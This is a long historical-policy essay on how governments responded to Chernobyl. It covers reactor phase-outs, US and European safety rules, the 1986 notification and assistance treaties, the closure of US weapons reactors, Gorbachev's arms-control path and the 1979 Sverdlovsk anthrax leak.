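The same study also found that democracies kept their old reactors running longer because few new ones were opening. After 1986, the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere. The economists used records of past incidents to predict that older reactors and older designs would have more of them, so a policy that people adopted out of caution may have left them with riskier plants. However, the economists did not observe an actual rise in accidents, and old reactors have received new safety equipment since 1986.

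The July 2024 paper is marked as preliminary, and its findings may change. Its first author, Makarin, lists it on his website with the note "major revision coming".

### How long the caution lasted

Csereklyei estimates that the effect on construction wore off in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005. It was still present in Belgium, Canada, France and Germany in 2009, when her data end. Finland had halted its nuclear plans because of Chernobyl. Its parliament rejected a fifth reactor in 1993 and approved one in 2002, and construction began in 2005. The 16 years between the accident and the approval seem a fair measure of how long an accident can delay a project that still has determined backers.

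Four other countries took longer to decide, and two of them have since reversed themselves:

| Country | Decision to leave nuclear power | Later changes | Reactors in operation, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Agreement with utilities in 2000, law in 2002 | Longer lifetimes in 2010, faster exit after Fukushima in 2011 | 0 |
| Italy | Referendum in 1987 | Plan for new reactors from 2008, defeated in a 2011 referendum; government bill to allow them in 2025 | 0 |
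| Sweden | Referendum in 1980 | Replacement reactors legal from 2011; state loans for new ones from 2025 | 6 |
| Belgium | Law in 2003 | Two reactors extended to 2035; phase-out law repealed in 2025 | 2 |

Only Italy's decision followed directly from Chernobyl. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and Fukushima influenced that date more than Chernobyl did, since Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the Fukushima accident. But the Social Democrats and the Greens had passed the original phase-out law, which Merkel first relaxed and then tightened. The Social Democrats had committed themselves to a phase-out at Nuremberg in August 1986, kept that commitment through twelve more years in opposition, and acted on it after most voters had stopped thinking about Chernobyl. The German coalition that took office in May 2025 did not plan to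 restart the reactors.

Elsewhere, governments have changed their minds about nuclear power mainly because of energy supplies. Belgium kept its two youngest reactors after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas became scarce. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) links the latest revival to the Iran war. SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* reports that US President Donald Trump signed four orders in May 2025 to speed up licensing and called for 300 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity by 2050.

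Political support for nuclear power has returned faster than reactors have. Poland abandoned a half-built station at Żarnowiec in 1990, after protests that drew on the memory of Chernobyl. It now has the most advanced project among countries hoping to build their first nuclear plant with Western help, according to The Loop's *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment*, but work on the reactors has not begun.

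## Which safety rules changed, at home and between states?

After Chernobyl, Western regulators had to decide whether to tighten the safety rules for their own reactors. In the United States, the NRC took three years to conclude that the accident mostly did not justify tighter rules. *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation* (NUREG-1251), an NRC staff report of April 1989, found no need for immediate changes to the rules for designing or running commercial reactors. The staff pointed to differences between Soviet and American designs and thought that existing rules already covered most of what had gone wrong. They left the ten-mile emergency planning zone unchanged, partly because the release at Chernobyl had depended on the design of the Soviet RBMK reactor.

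This was a more careful version of the argument the industry had made in 1986. Unlike Walske, the NRC's staff did not rule out a large accident. They listed issues for further study, including operator training, the approval of unusual tests, accidents that begin at low power, fires in radioactive areas, and how well a containment would survive a meltdown.

The list led to 23 research tasks, which the NRC's *Summary of Chernobyl Followup Research Activities* (1992) describes. The staff began only three of them as a direct result of Chernobyl. A fourth was partly a response to the accident but would have gone ahead anyway, and the other 19 were limited adjustments to existing projects.

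One of the three new tasks dealt with broken rules. Researchers screened more than 1,200 reports of incidents at American plants between January 1984 and July 1988, and found 707 cases in which someone had failed to follow a procedure. The true number was probably higher, since they saw only a sample of the reports. The NRC had judged ten of the failures wilful, another 118 might have been, and the other 579 were inadvertent, often because the written procedure was vague or wrong. None had harmed the public. The staff decided that the findings did not call for strong and immediate action, but they widened a project to improve written procedures.

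For the fourth task, NRC staff reviewed the routine equipment checks that the agency required and found that some shut reactors down by accident, wore out emergency generators or exposed workers to radiation. Although Chernobyl's reactor had exploded during a test, they recommended relaxing 53 requirements across the two main reactor types.

The NRC's review largely left out the American reactors most like Chernobyl's. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, the only commercial plant with a graphite core, was cooled by helium and closed in 1989, so the NRC staff dropped the work they had planned for it. The Hanford reactor belonged to the Energy Department, so the NRC had no authority over it. The department shut it down for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it, a bigger step than any the NRC required of a commercial plant.

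Critics thought the NRC had limited its own power to require safety improvements. *Complacency on Nuclear Safety*, an opinion article that the Los Angeles Times ran two weeks after the accident, complained that a recent NRC rule put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to add a safety feature to an existing plant. It cited Sweden, West Germany and Japan as stricter. The burden of proof mattered a great deal when regulators later considered what to do if a containment was about to burst.

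### Filtered vents in Europe

If a core melts and nothing cools the containment, steam and gas can raise the pressure inside until the building fails. Operators can prevent this by opening a vent, but that releases radioactive material. A filter on the vent can remove most of this material before it reaches the air. At Olkiluoto in Finland, the gas would bubble through a tank of chemically treated water and then pass through steel fibres. The designers intended this to catch 99.9 per cent of radioactive particles and 99 per cent of gaseous iodine. Noble gases such as xenon would still escape.

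Sweden decided to fit its reactors with filters before Chernobyl. In 1981, because of Three Mile Island, its government required reactors to hold back 99.9 per cent of each radioactive substance except noble gases in a severe accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status Report on Filtered Containment Venting* (2014). *The Filtered Venting System Under Construction at Barsebäck* (Persson, 1985) describes the first installation, without which the plant would have lost its licence in September 1986.

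After Chernobyl, other countries also moved to adopt filtered vents. West Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, an expert panel, recommended them for one main type of reactor in December 1986 and for the other in June 1987. The utilities agreed to fit them voluntarily. Switzerland began work on its requirements in November 1986 and had filters in its plants by 1993. Finland fitted the Olkiluoto reactors with filters in the late 1980s, and France had them by the early 1990s, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*.

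A filter could not have helped at Chernobyl, where the reactor had no containment to vent and blew apart within seconds. The NRC's *Task CH3* states that filtered venting has "no specific Chernobyl counterpart". European regulators were therefore preparing for a different kind of accident, one that could happen in their own reactors. They took Chernobyl as a warning about those reactors without supposing that they resembled an RBMK. The German panel also relied on a study of West German reactors that had begun in 1981, so Chernobyl probably hastened a decision that engineers were already considering.

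The NRC also considered filters but decided against them. In 1989 the commissioners told their staff to approve stronger vents at any plant with General Electric's Mark I containment whose owner volunteered, and every owner had installed them or planned to by 1992. A pool of water inside the containment would catch part of the radioactive material before the gas left through the vent. The staff concluded that external filters "do not appear to be cost effective". They also wrote that their work on containments did not stem from Chernobyl.

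American and French studies both found that a filter would cut the cost of a radioactive release by about a factor of ten. But the Americans multiplied that benefit by the low probability of a meltdown, and the result was too small to justify the expense. Most of the other countries in the Nuclear Energy Agency's survey considered the reduction in harm reason enough for a filter. Sweden had chosen its strict limit because it placed a very high value on uncontaminated land. The American method is reasonable if the probability is right, but engineers had to estimate that probability for accidents that had hardly ever happened.

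American regulators changed their rules more after the Fukushima accident in Japan, an ally, than after Chernobyl in the rival Soviet Union. The reactors that melted in 2011 had Mark I containments, as did some American plants, while the Chernobyl reactor was unlike American designs. In March 2012 the NRC ordered reliable vents at all American plants with Mark I containments or their successor, the Mark II. A year later it required vents that would still work after the core had melted. The commissioners again declined to require filters, and *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (Kearney, 2017) reports that they stopped work on a possible rule in August 2015.

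### From operator error to design

The lessons regulators drew also depended on what they thought had caused the accident, and the official account changed. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, INSAG, the IAEA's group of safety advisers, based its first report on the account that the Soviet scientist Valery Legasov presented in Vienna in August 1986. Both accounts acknowledged weaknesses in the reactor but held that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned them into a disaster.

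INSAG revised its account in 1992, after Soviet investigators had re-examined the accident. The operators had broken a rule that required them to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core, but staff at RBMK plants understood this limit as a way to keep the power evenly distributed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nothing in the reactor's documents warned them that an emergency shutdown with so few rods in place could strengthen the reaction.

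The IAEA presented the new report as an update and said that INSAG stood by its general conclusions from 1986. But the emphasis had changed considerably. Ten years after the accident, an IAEA article put severe deficiencies in the reactor's design first among the causes.

If the operators were mainly to blame, the West had reason to worry about its own plants, because the operators at Three Mile Island had also made serious mistakes. A mainly design-related cause would make Western reactors look better and the remaining RBMKs look worse. The NRC took its facts from the 1986 Soviet and INSAG reports, which helps to explain why one of its few new projects was about people who break procedures.

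Both INSAG reports also criticised poor "safety culture", a phrase INSAG coined in the first report for the habits and attitudes that lead everyone in an organisation to put safety first. It could cover both the operators who continued the test and the chief designer who left a known fault in the control rods. That breadth probably helped the phrase spread, because any country could resolve to improve its safety culture without admitting that its reactors were badly designed. By 1994 the phrase had appeared in a treaty.

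### Two treaties in five months

On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two treaties at a special session in Vienna. One covered notification of accidents, which the Tokyo summit had called for and Gorbachev had proposed, and the other covered emergency help.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, available in full from the Centre for International Law, applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected when and where it happened and what kind of accident it was. It must then promptly pass on what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures. If the treaty had been in force in April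 1986, Moscow would have had to warn Sweden before workers at Forsmark discovered the fallout.

The treaty has several gaps. It sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for a late warning, and the country responsible first judges whether the release could matter to other countries. A country need not report an accident whose effects stay within its borders. The treaty covers every kind of reactor, including military ones, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. States can also opt out of its procedures for settling disputes. A duty to notify is also of limited use when officials do not believe the reports they receive, as some in Moscow did not on the first day.

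The second treaty, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law), requires even less. A country may request help from any other member, which must promptly reply whether it can help and on what terms, but may refuse. Most of the text deals with practical matters that could otherwise delay a rescue. For example, the country that asked for help directs the work on its own territory and protects foreign helpers from arrest and lawsuits, although it can opt out of some of these duties when it joins. No country has to ask for help, so Moscow would still have been free to ignore the American offer of April 1986.

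### Making reactors safer

Neither treaty required anyone to improve a reactor. The companies and state agencies that ran nuclear plants tried to do so themselves in 1989, when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with members from both East and West. The Option Space, a newsletter on the governance of artificial intelligence, traces WANO's methods to an institute that American utilities had set up after Three Mile Island. Experts from other plants inspect a member's plant, compare its performance with other plants and recommend improvements. WANO has no legal power and keeps its reviews confidential, so it relies on managers caring what their peers think.

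Governments took until 1994 to agree on a treaty about the plants themselves, the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Its preamble, which *Nuclear Safety* (2019) reproduces, reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over a plant. The treaty sets broad duties, such as having an effective regulator, but few technical standards. Members submit reports every three years and question one another about them, but no international inspector can order a member to close a reactor. At an extra meeting after Fukushima, Slovenia reported that it would install a filtered vent at its Krško plant.

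Western governments had more influence over Soviet-built reactors because they could offer money. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, many of these reactors stood in countries that could not easily afford to improve or replace them. G7 leaders agreed on an aid programme in 1992, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development opened a nuclear safety fund a year later. Ukraine, which had kept Chernobyl's other reactors in service, agreed in 1995 to close the plant in return for Western support and shut the last reactor in December 2000. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria closed older Soviet-built reactors as a condition of joining the European Union.

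After the accident, Soviet engineers also altered the fuel and control rods in the remaining RBMKs, so that steam had less effect on the reaction and an emergency shutdown worked faster. Russia still runs several of these reactors. The changes and the aid both addressed the reactor's design, which INSAG had at first treated as the lesser problem.

### Why the first treaties came so quickly

The Option Space compared Chernobyl with Three Mile Island, the hole in the ozone layer and the COVID-19 pandemic to find out when an alarming event leads to an international agreement. It proposed five conditions: an existing agency that can bring states together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments willing to cooperate, and solutions that are ready to use.

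Chernobyl met all five conditions. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, and both blocs trusted the agency's experts. Nobody could dispute where the fallout had come from or that it had crossed borders. Western governments wanted a warning system, and Gorbachev wanted to show that he was open to one. The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance by early 1985, so its lawyers had something to build on.

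Different obstacles delayed agreement in the other cases. Scientists first warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could damage the ozone layer, but states did not agree to limit them until 1987, after scientists had discovered the ozone hole and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. COVID-19 did enormous harm in every country, but governments quarrelled over its origin. They needed more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and the United States stayed out.

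The Option Space mentions Fukushima only briefly, as an accident that received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led to a non-binding plan. It makes a useful test of the five conditions:

| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Very little |
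| Willing governments | Little interest in a treaty | Yes | For voluntary measures |
| Ready solutions | Mostly domestic | Yes | Yes |
| Result | No treaty | Two treaties in five months | Action plan in six months |

Fukushima fits the explanation fairly well. Most of the fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific, so other countries suffered little direct harm. There was also less need for a new treaty, because Japan belonged to the notification convention, which had not existed when Chernobyl happened, and alerted the IAEA on the day of the earthquake. The IAEA's governing board approved the action plan that September.

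The five conditions are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. The Option Space derived them from the same few cases they are supposed to explain. Chernobyl met all five, so it cannot show which ones were essential. The newsletter calls its findings a rough map.

The 1986 conventions adopted after Chernobyl were easy to join because they required states only to share information about an accident and to answer requests for help. Governments had just as good a reason to agree on how to build and run reactors, but a treaty on that took eight years and still left the details to each country. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to this later treaty that would have made members upgrade their older plants and meet stricter standards in new ones. The European Union adopted binding safety objectives in 2014, but the Swiss proposal didn't win enough support among the treaty's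 members. In February 2015 they settled for a declaration with similar aims but no legal force.

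## Did the accident affect the nuclear arms race?

Chernobyl affected American weapons reactors faster than civilian ones. The civilian regulator took three years to decide that it needed to make few changes. By the end of 1986, the Energy Department, which made the material for the country's warheads, had already decided to close its largest plutonium reactor for repairs. The accident did not have such swift effects anywhere else, according to Physics Today's *DOE Wants New Weapons Reactors to Replace Aging, Troubled Ones*. The United States had these reactors to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, or at least level with it, so closing one because of a Soviet accident was nearly the opposite of competing in the arms race.

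### The N Reactor

The Hanford reactor that Reagan's spokesman had defended in Bali was the N Reactor. It had run since 1963 and produced about 20 per cent of the plutonium in American nuclear weapons, according to Physics Today's *DOE shuts N-Reactor for safety repairs but fears persist*. Like Chernobyl's RBMK, it had a graphite core, no containment dome, and a cooling system of more than 1,000 separate tubes. Its building could withstand only 5 pounds per square inch, compared with about 50 at a modern American power plant.

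John Herrington, the energy secretary, ordered several reviews. His department's own audits found nothing drastically wrong. In May he appointed six outside experts to examine the N Reactor and asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study 11 of the department's larger reactors. James Weaver, a Democratic congressman from Oregon, proposed shutting down the N Reactor until the reviews were complete. The White House and the Energy Department argued that the reactor's safety record was superb and that the country needed the plutonium, and the House rejected the proposal in July.

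In August 1986, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, published *Comparison of DOE's Hanford N-Reactor With the Chernobyl Reactor*. It concluded that the most important difference was probably that overheated cooling water tended to raise the power in an RBMK but lowered it in the N Reactor. The N Reactor had much less graphite per tonne of uranium, so it needed the water to help slow the neutrons, and losing water weakened the reaction.

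The N Reactor's control rods could also travel three-quarters of the way into the core in 1.5 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds at Chernobyl. If they failed, balls containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, would drop into the core under their own weight. A separate system cooled the graphite. Only 240 people lived within ten miles of the reactor.

Less reassuringly, the N Reactor's metal fuel would produce more hydrogen, an explosive gas, than Chernobyl's oxide fuel if it reacted with water in an accident. The reactor was also three years past its expected life, and GAO estimated that running it beyond 2000 would require up to $1.2 billion in renovations. Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican who had requested the audit, called the department's plans to upgrade the reactor "foolish from an economic standpoint", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Cost of Refitting Hanford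 Nuclear Reactor Put at $1.2 Billion by GAO*. The reactor's operator replied that Hatfield wanted to end weapons production altogether.

The six outside experts agreed that an accident like Chernobyl's was impossible or implausible at Hanford, but all warned that the department had not properly assessed the danger of a hydrogen explosion. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, calculated that the N Reactor could produce about 16 times as much hydrogen as the most common type of American power reactor. Like the European regulators who fitted filtered vents, the experts responded to the Soviet accident by looking for different weaknesses in their own country's reactors.

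Two of the six experts, Louis Roddis and Harold Lewis, recommended closing the N Reactor permanently unless national security required its plutonium. Roddis, who had once run New York's main electricity company, quoted a government safety committee that had warned in 1966 that the reactor was riskier than a civilian one and that only military need could justify it. Lewis, a physicist, rejected the argument that 23 years without a serious accident proved the reactor safe. He pointed out that Three Mile Island had come after several hundred years of combined American reactor experience, and Chernobyl after thousands of years worldwide. The other four thought the N Reactor could run for another three to five years if the department repaired it.

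On 12 December 1986 Joseph Salgado, the department's under secretary, announced a six-month shutdown and $50 million of safety work. He refused to close the reactor for good because "national security reasons do not allow the permanent shutdown", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down*. Another Los Angeles Times article, *U.S. to Shut Down, Modify Chernobyl-Like Reactor*, quoted him as saying that the weapons programme lacked the "excess capacity" to do without it. He also rejected a permanent body of independent safety inspectors and a containment dome, which he thought was not worth building for a reactor that would probably close in the 1990s. A Pentagon spokesman said that losing six months of production would have no profound effect on national security.

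### Why it never restarted

Operators shut down the N Reactor in January 1987, and it never ran again. By February 1988, the safety work had cost $70 million and was within two months of completion, but the department wanted to mothball the reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *$70-Million Overhaul of Nuclear Reactor Nearly Done*. Closing it would save $150 million in running costs the following year. Officials said the country had substantial plutonium reserves and could recover more from warheads it was about to withdraw under a new missile treaty with the Soviet Union.

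That month the department put the reactor on cold standby, meaning engineers could restart it within three years. The department gave up that option in July 1991 after reviewing the country's defence needs, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Environmental Assessment for the Deactivation of the N Reactor Facilities* (1995).

*To Reprocess or Not to Reprocess*, by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, attributes the closure to safety problems that people raised after Chernobyl. This explains the 1987 shutdown well but the 1988 decision less well, because the department had by then paid to fix many of those problems. In December 1986 Salgado had said that the weapons programme could not spare the reactor. Fourteen months later the programme had managed without it for a year, the treaty was expected to provide a new supply of plutonium, and the department needed to save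 money.

The N Reactor would soon have closed anyway because of its age. Radiation was making its graphite blocks swell, and the stack was rising towards the shielding above it. Roddis expected the stack to reach the shielding in 1990 or 1991, while a department spokeswoman later said the mid-1990s. Chernobyl therefore ended the reactor's production roughly three to eight years early. Lapses in safety and security also held up plutonium at Hanford, leading the department to temporarily close the site's two plutonium processing plants in October 1986.

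The N Reactor came under suspicion because it used graphite, as Chernobyl did, but its real faults had little to do with that resemblance. Westinghouse Hanford Company's *Chernobyl Lessons Learned Review of N Reactor* (1987) concluded that a runaway power surge like Chernobyl's was physically impossible there and that graphite had not materially contributed to the Soviet accident. The second claim goes too far, because graphite played a part in the RBMK's power surge. Westinghouse was also running the reactor by the time it published the review, but the government's auditors had reached the same conclusion about how the N Reactor would respond to overheating. The experts called in because of the graphite then found the hydrogen problem, worn-out parts and lax management.

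### Savannah River

The department's other weapons reactors, at Savannah River in South Carolina, made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear warheads. Unlike plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years, tritium decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, so the military needed a steady supply. By 1988 the three reactors still in use were all more than 30 years old. They ran at about half power because engineers doubted that the emergency cooling would cope with a severe accident.

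On 7 August 1988 operators began to restart one of them, the P reactor, after four months of work to strengthen it against earthquakes. Some of the tritium inside had meanwhile decayed into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons. Nobody had allowed for this, and the operators had to withdraw the control rods much further than the engineers had predicted. They noticed the discrepancy but kept raising the power until the reactor could no longer sustain it. Two days later the department let them try again, and on 10 August the power briefly rose and nobody could explain why. They shut the reactor down on 17 August.

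This resembled the night at Chernobyl, when operators had also pulled out control rods to overcome a build-up of material that absorbed neutrons. One official told *Physics Today* that it could have led to a similar disaster in the worst circumstances. In *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C*, Peach (1988), a GAO official, told Congress that the P reactor had never been out of control or endangered anyone. His concern was that the staff had continued without understanding the problem. The rules for civilian reactors would have required them to stop.

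Chernobyl had made such an incident harder to keep quiet. Herrington had requested a National Academies study because of the accident, and the study led the department to set up an outside safety committee under John Ahearne, the former NRC chairman. Ahearne learned of the failed restart from a newspaper reporter, a week after the department did, and complained. But the reactors were already in trouble before Chernobyl added to the scrutiny. The GAO had been criticising Savannah River since the early 1980s, and the department's own inspectors had faulted the operators' training in a review after Three Mile Island.

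All three reactors were out of service by the end of August 1988. The department spent about $1.5 billion repairing and modernising one of them, the K reactor, but put it on cold standby in 1993 (Lippman, 1993, *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut; 1,200 Layoffs Set*). At the time, the K reactor was the country's only source of new tritium.

The government had intended to continue production. Four days before the P reactor's failed restart, Herrington had proposed building two new reactors on "an urgent schedule", at an estimated cost of $6.8 billion. One would have met all of the military's current demand for tritium, and the other would have added half that amount. The safety problems had persuaded him to replace the old reactors with greater capacity, but the end of the Cold War removed the need, and neither reactor was built.

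### What Chernobyl taught Gorbachev

A common, more ambitious claim is that Chernobyl helped end the arms race by changing Gorbachev's mind. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, written after his death in 2022, argues that the accident brought him to his senses about the weapons he controlled. Gorbachev (2006) encouraged this view, writing for the twentieth anniversary that Chernobyl "opened my eyes like nothing else." He said he could now imagine much more clearly what a nuclear bomb might do, and cited experts who thought a single SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, could contain 100 Chernobyls.

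There is also evidence from 1986, which matters because people often improve their stories over 20 years. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant, took notes at meetings of the Politburo, the small group that ran the Soviet Union. *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986* (Chernyaev, 1986) records Gorbachev's warning that one or two more such accidents would leave the country worse off than "a total nuclear war". According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), he returned to the comparison on 3 July, calling the accident "close to the use of a weapon of mass destruction". The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, said much the same and added that the storage of nuclear warheads was also poor.

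The notes show that Soviet leaders were making the comparison with nuclear war within weeks. However, they were discussing reactors, and Gorbachev used the comparison to frighten officials into taking safety seriously. He did not argue at either meeting that the country should therefore give up missiles. Sokolov drew no such conclusion, since a year later he fiercely opposed one of Gorbachev's main missile concessions. Even when Gorbachev called for openness on 3 July, he made an exception for specifically military matters.

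### The road to the missile treaty

The treaty that gave Washington spare plutonium banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both governments had been moving towards it before the accident:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel new American missiles in Europe if Moscow scraps its own |
| August 1985 | Gorbachev suspends Soviet nuclear tests |
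| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev proposes abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| **April 1986** | **Chernobyl** |
| October 1986 | Summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, ends without agreement |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev agrees to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty |

The January 1986 plan already included removing all medium-range missiles from Europe. It came from the Soviet military, as Savranskaya and Blanton explain in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Officers on the General Staff had begun drafting it in the spring of 1985, partly because a world without nuclear weapons would leave the Soviet Union with the stronger conventional army in Europe. Their planners also knew from studies in 1968 and 1972 that troops could not advance far across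 a nuclear battlefield and that most would die of radiation. Reagan took the plan seriously, writing in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down".

In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, the historian Vladislav Zubok argues that Gorbachev first saw disarmament mainly as a way to improve relations with the West and free money for reform, but that Chernobyl "forced his hand" and made disarmament a moral duty as well. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, later said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Gorbachev also made a new argument to the former American president Richard Nixon, who was visiting Moscow. He said that a country losing an arms race could simply explode its weapons on its own soil, killing itself at once and its enemy slowly.

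Zubok writes that immediately after the accident, Gorbachev resolved to achieve a breakthrough in arms control. Later in 1986 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces for the first time, and in August Gorbachev suggested the meeting in Reykjavik. The timing is consistent with the accident having had an influence, and the Soviet government had a new reason to accept inspectors after its secrecy had embarrassed it. But Gorbachev had wanted arms cuts before the accident, and Zubok also stresses Gorbachev's desire for reform, his personality and his dealings with Western leaders.

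At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev insisted on limits to Reagan's missile defence plan and Reagan refused. Chernobyl may have changed how Gorbachev thought about nuclear war, but it did not persuade him to drop this condition.

He dropped it for medium-range missiles the following February. Savranskaya and Blanton attribute the change to a fading fear of missile defence, growing trust after two summits, and a memorandum from his adviser Alexander Yakovlev. Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev needed a separate missile treaty quickly if he wanted a larger agreement while Reagan was still president. None of these reasons depended on the Chernobyl accident.

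Chernobyl may have helped Gorbachev more in his struggles with his own officials. In *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*, Zubok describes how Gorbachev turned on the ageing leaders of the Soviet nuclear industry that summer, unfairly in Zubok's view, and treated the accident as proof that the whole system was sick. He did something similar in May 1987, after a young West German amateur pilot landed a small plane beside Red Square. He took the armed forces' failure to stop the plane as an opportunity to remove Sokolov, who had called the sacrifice of a new Soviet missile a "state crime". The landing therefore did more than Chernobyl to weaken military opposition to the treaty.

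Another theory is that the clean-up left too little money for weapons. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the Soviet prime minister, estimated in early 1989 that Chernobyl had cost about 8 billion roubles. Gorbachev rejected the theory, pointing out that he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the accident. That date shows that the cost of the clean-up did not start his campaign, and it also counts against the idea that Chernobyl first made him aware of the nuclear danger. The cost may still have strengthened his case that the country could not afford another round of the arms race. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who took part in disarmament talks in Moscow, credits Gorbachev, Reagan and the Western peace movements for the cuts and does not mention Chernobyl in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026).

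The evidence shows at most that Chernobyl strengthened a conviction Gorbachev already held and perhaps hurried him towards Reykjavik. The Soviet Union was mainly learning from its own disaster, so the American response is a better test of how a government treats a rival's accident. Chernobyl had a real but limited effect on American military work. It led the United States to close a reactor that made a fifth of the country's weapons plutonium, years before the reactor would have worn out. But officials at first agreed only to a pause that the Pentagon said it could accept, and they gave up the reactor once they had enough plutonium without it. The American and Soviet arsenals peaked at about 60,000 warheads in 1986 and shrank because the two governments agreed to cut them.

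## Why caution and not racing, when other rivals' accidents were read differently?

Americans have often used a rival's accident as evidence against the rival without changing much at home. They did so after anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in 1979, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and after a Russian missile exploded in 2019. COVID-19 comes closest to Chernobyl, because some people's suspicion that the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory led to limits on American research as well as anger at China.

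Six features of Chernobyl might explain why it made the West more cautious about its own reactors:

- It showed no superior Soviet capability, so the West had nothing to catch up with.
- Nobody intended it, so there was no attacker to punish.
- The fallout crossed borders and put people in other countries at risk.
- Western countries used related technology and could wonder about their own plants.
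- An antinuclear movement already existed and could make use of the news.
- Civil nuclear power offered no decisive prize for finishing first. A country that built reactors more slowly than its rival might pay more for electricity, but it would not lose a war.

Chernobyl had all six features, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Each of the other four cases lacked at least one feature or had it only partly.

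### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from infected livestock. Maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military site in the city with an anthrax plant, had failed to replace a vent filter, and the wind carried spores over the neighbourhoods to the southeast. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The Soviet Union and the United States had both signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans producing such weapons.

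The first report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister. By March 1980 the intelligence agencies had concluded that the outbreak was "a result of an accident" at the military site, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. They thought more anthrax had escaped than vaccine work or any other peaceful purpose could explain. All except the State Department thought it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but thought the evidence of current production too thin.

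American officials therefore blamed Moscow for the programme that the accident exposed, which was deliberate and broke a treaty. They never claimed that the Soviets had released the anthrax on purpose.

President Jimmy Carter's administration at first pursued the Sverdlovsk outbreak quietly. The head of the arms control agency briefed eight leading members of Congress and reported to the secretary of state that all of them were calm (Earle, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*). In October 1980 a new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, gave the Soviet ambassador a note warning that the unanswered questions could affect ratification of SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The ambassador replied that the two governments had already discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" (Muskie, in *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President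 Carter*). According to a State Department history, the outbreak also hurt talks on chemical and biological weapons, in which Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspect sites and Moscow refused.

Reagan's administration was much more vocal, combining Sverdlovsk with an accusation that Soviet allies were spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" on troops in Southeast Asia. Later investigations did not support the yellow rain accusation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, doubted both charges. As late as 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk.

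He was wrong about that. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson's team was able to visit. They mapped where the victims had been and found that nearly all of them had been inside a narrow plume downwind of Compound 19. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the Reagan administration had, if anything, understated the Soviet programme. After the accident, the programme had moved to a plant in Kazakhstan that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

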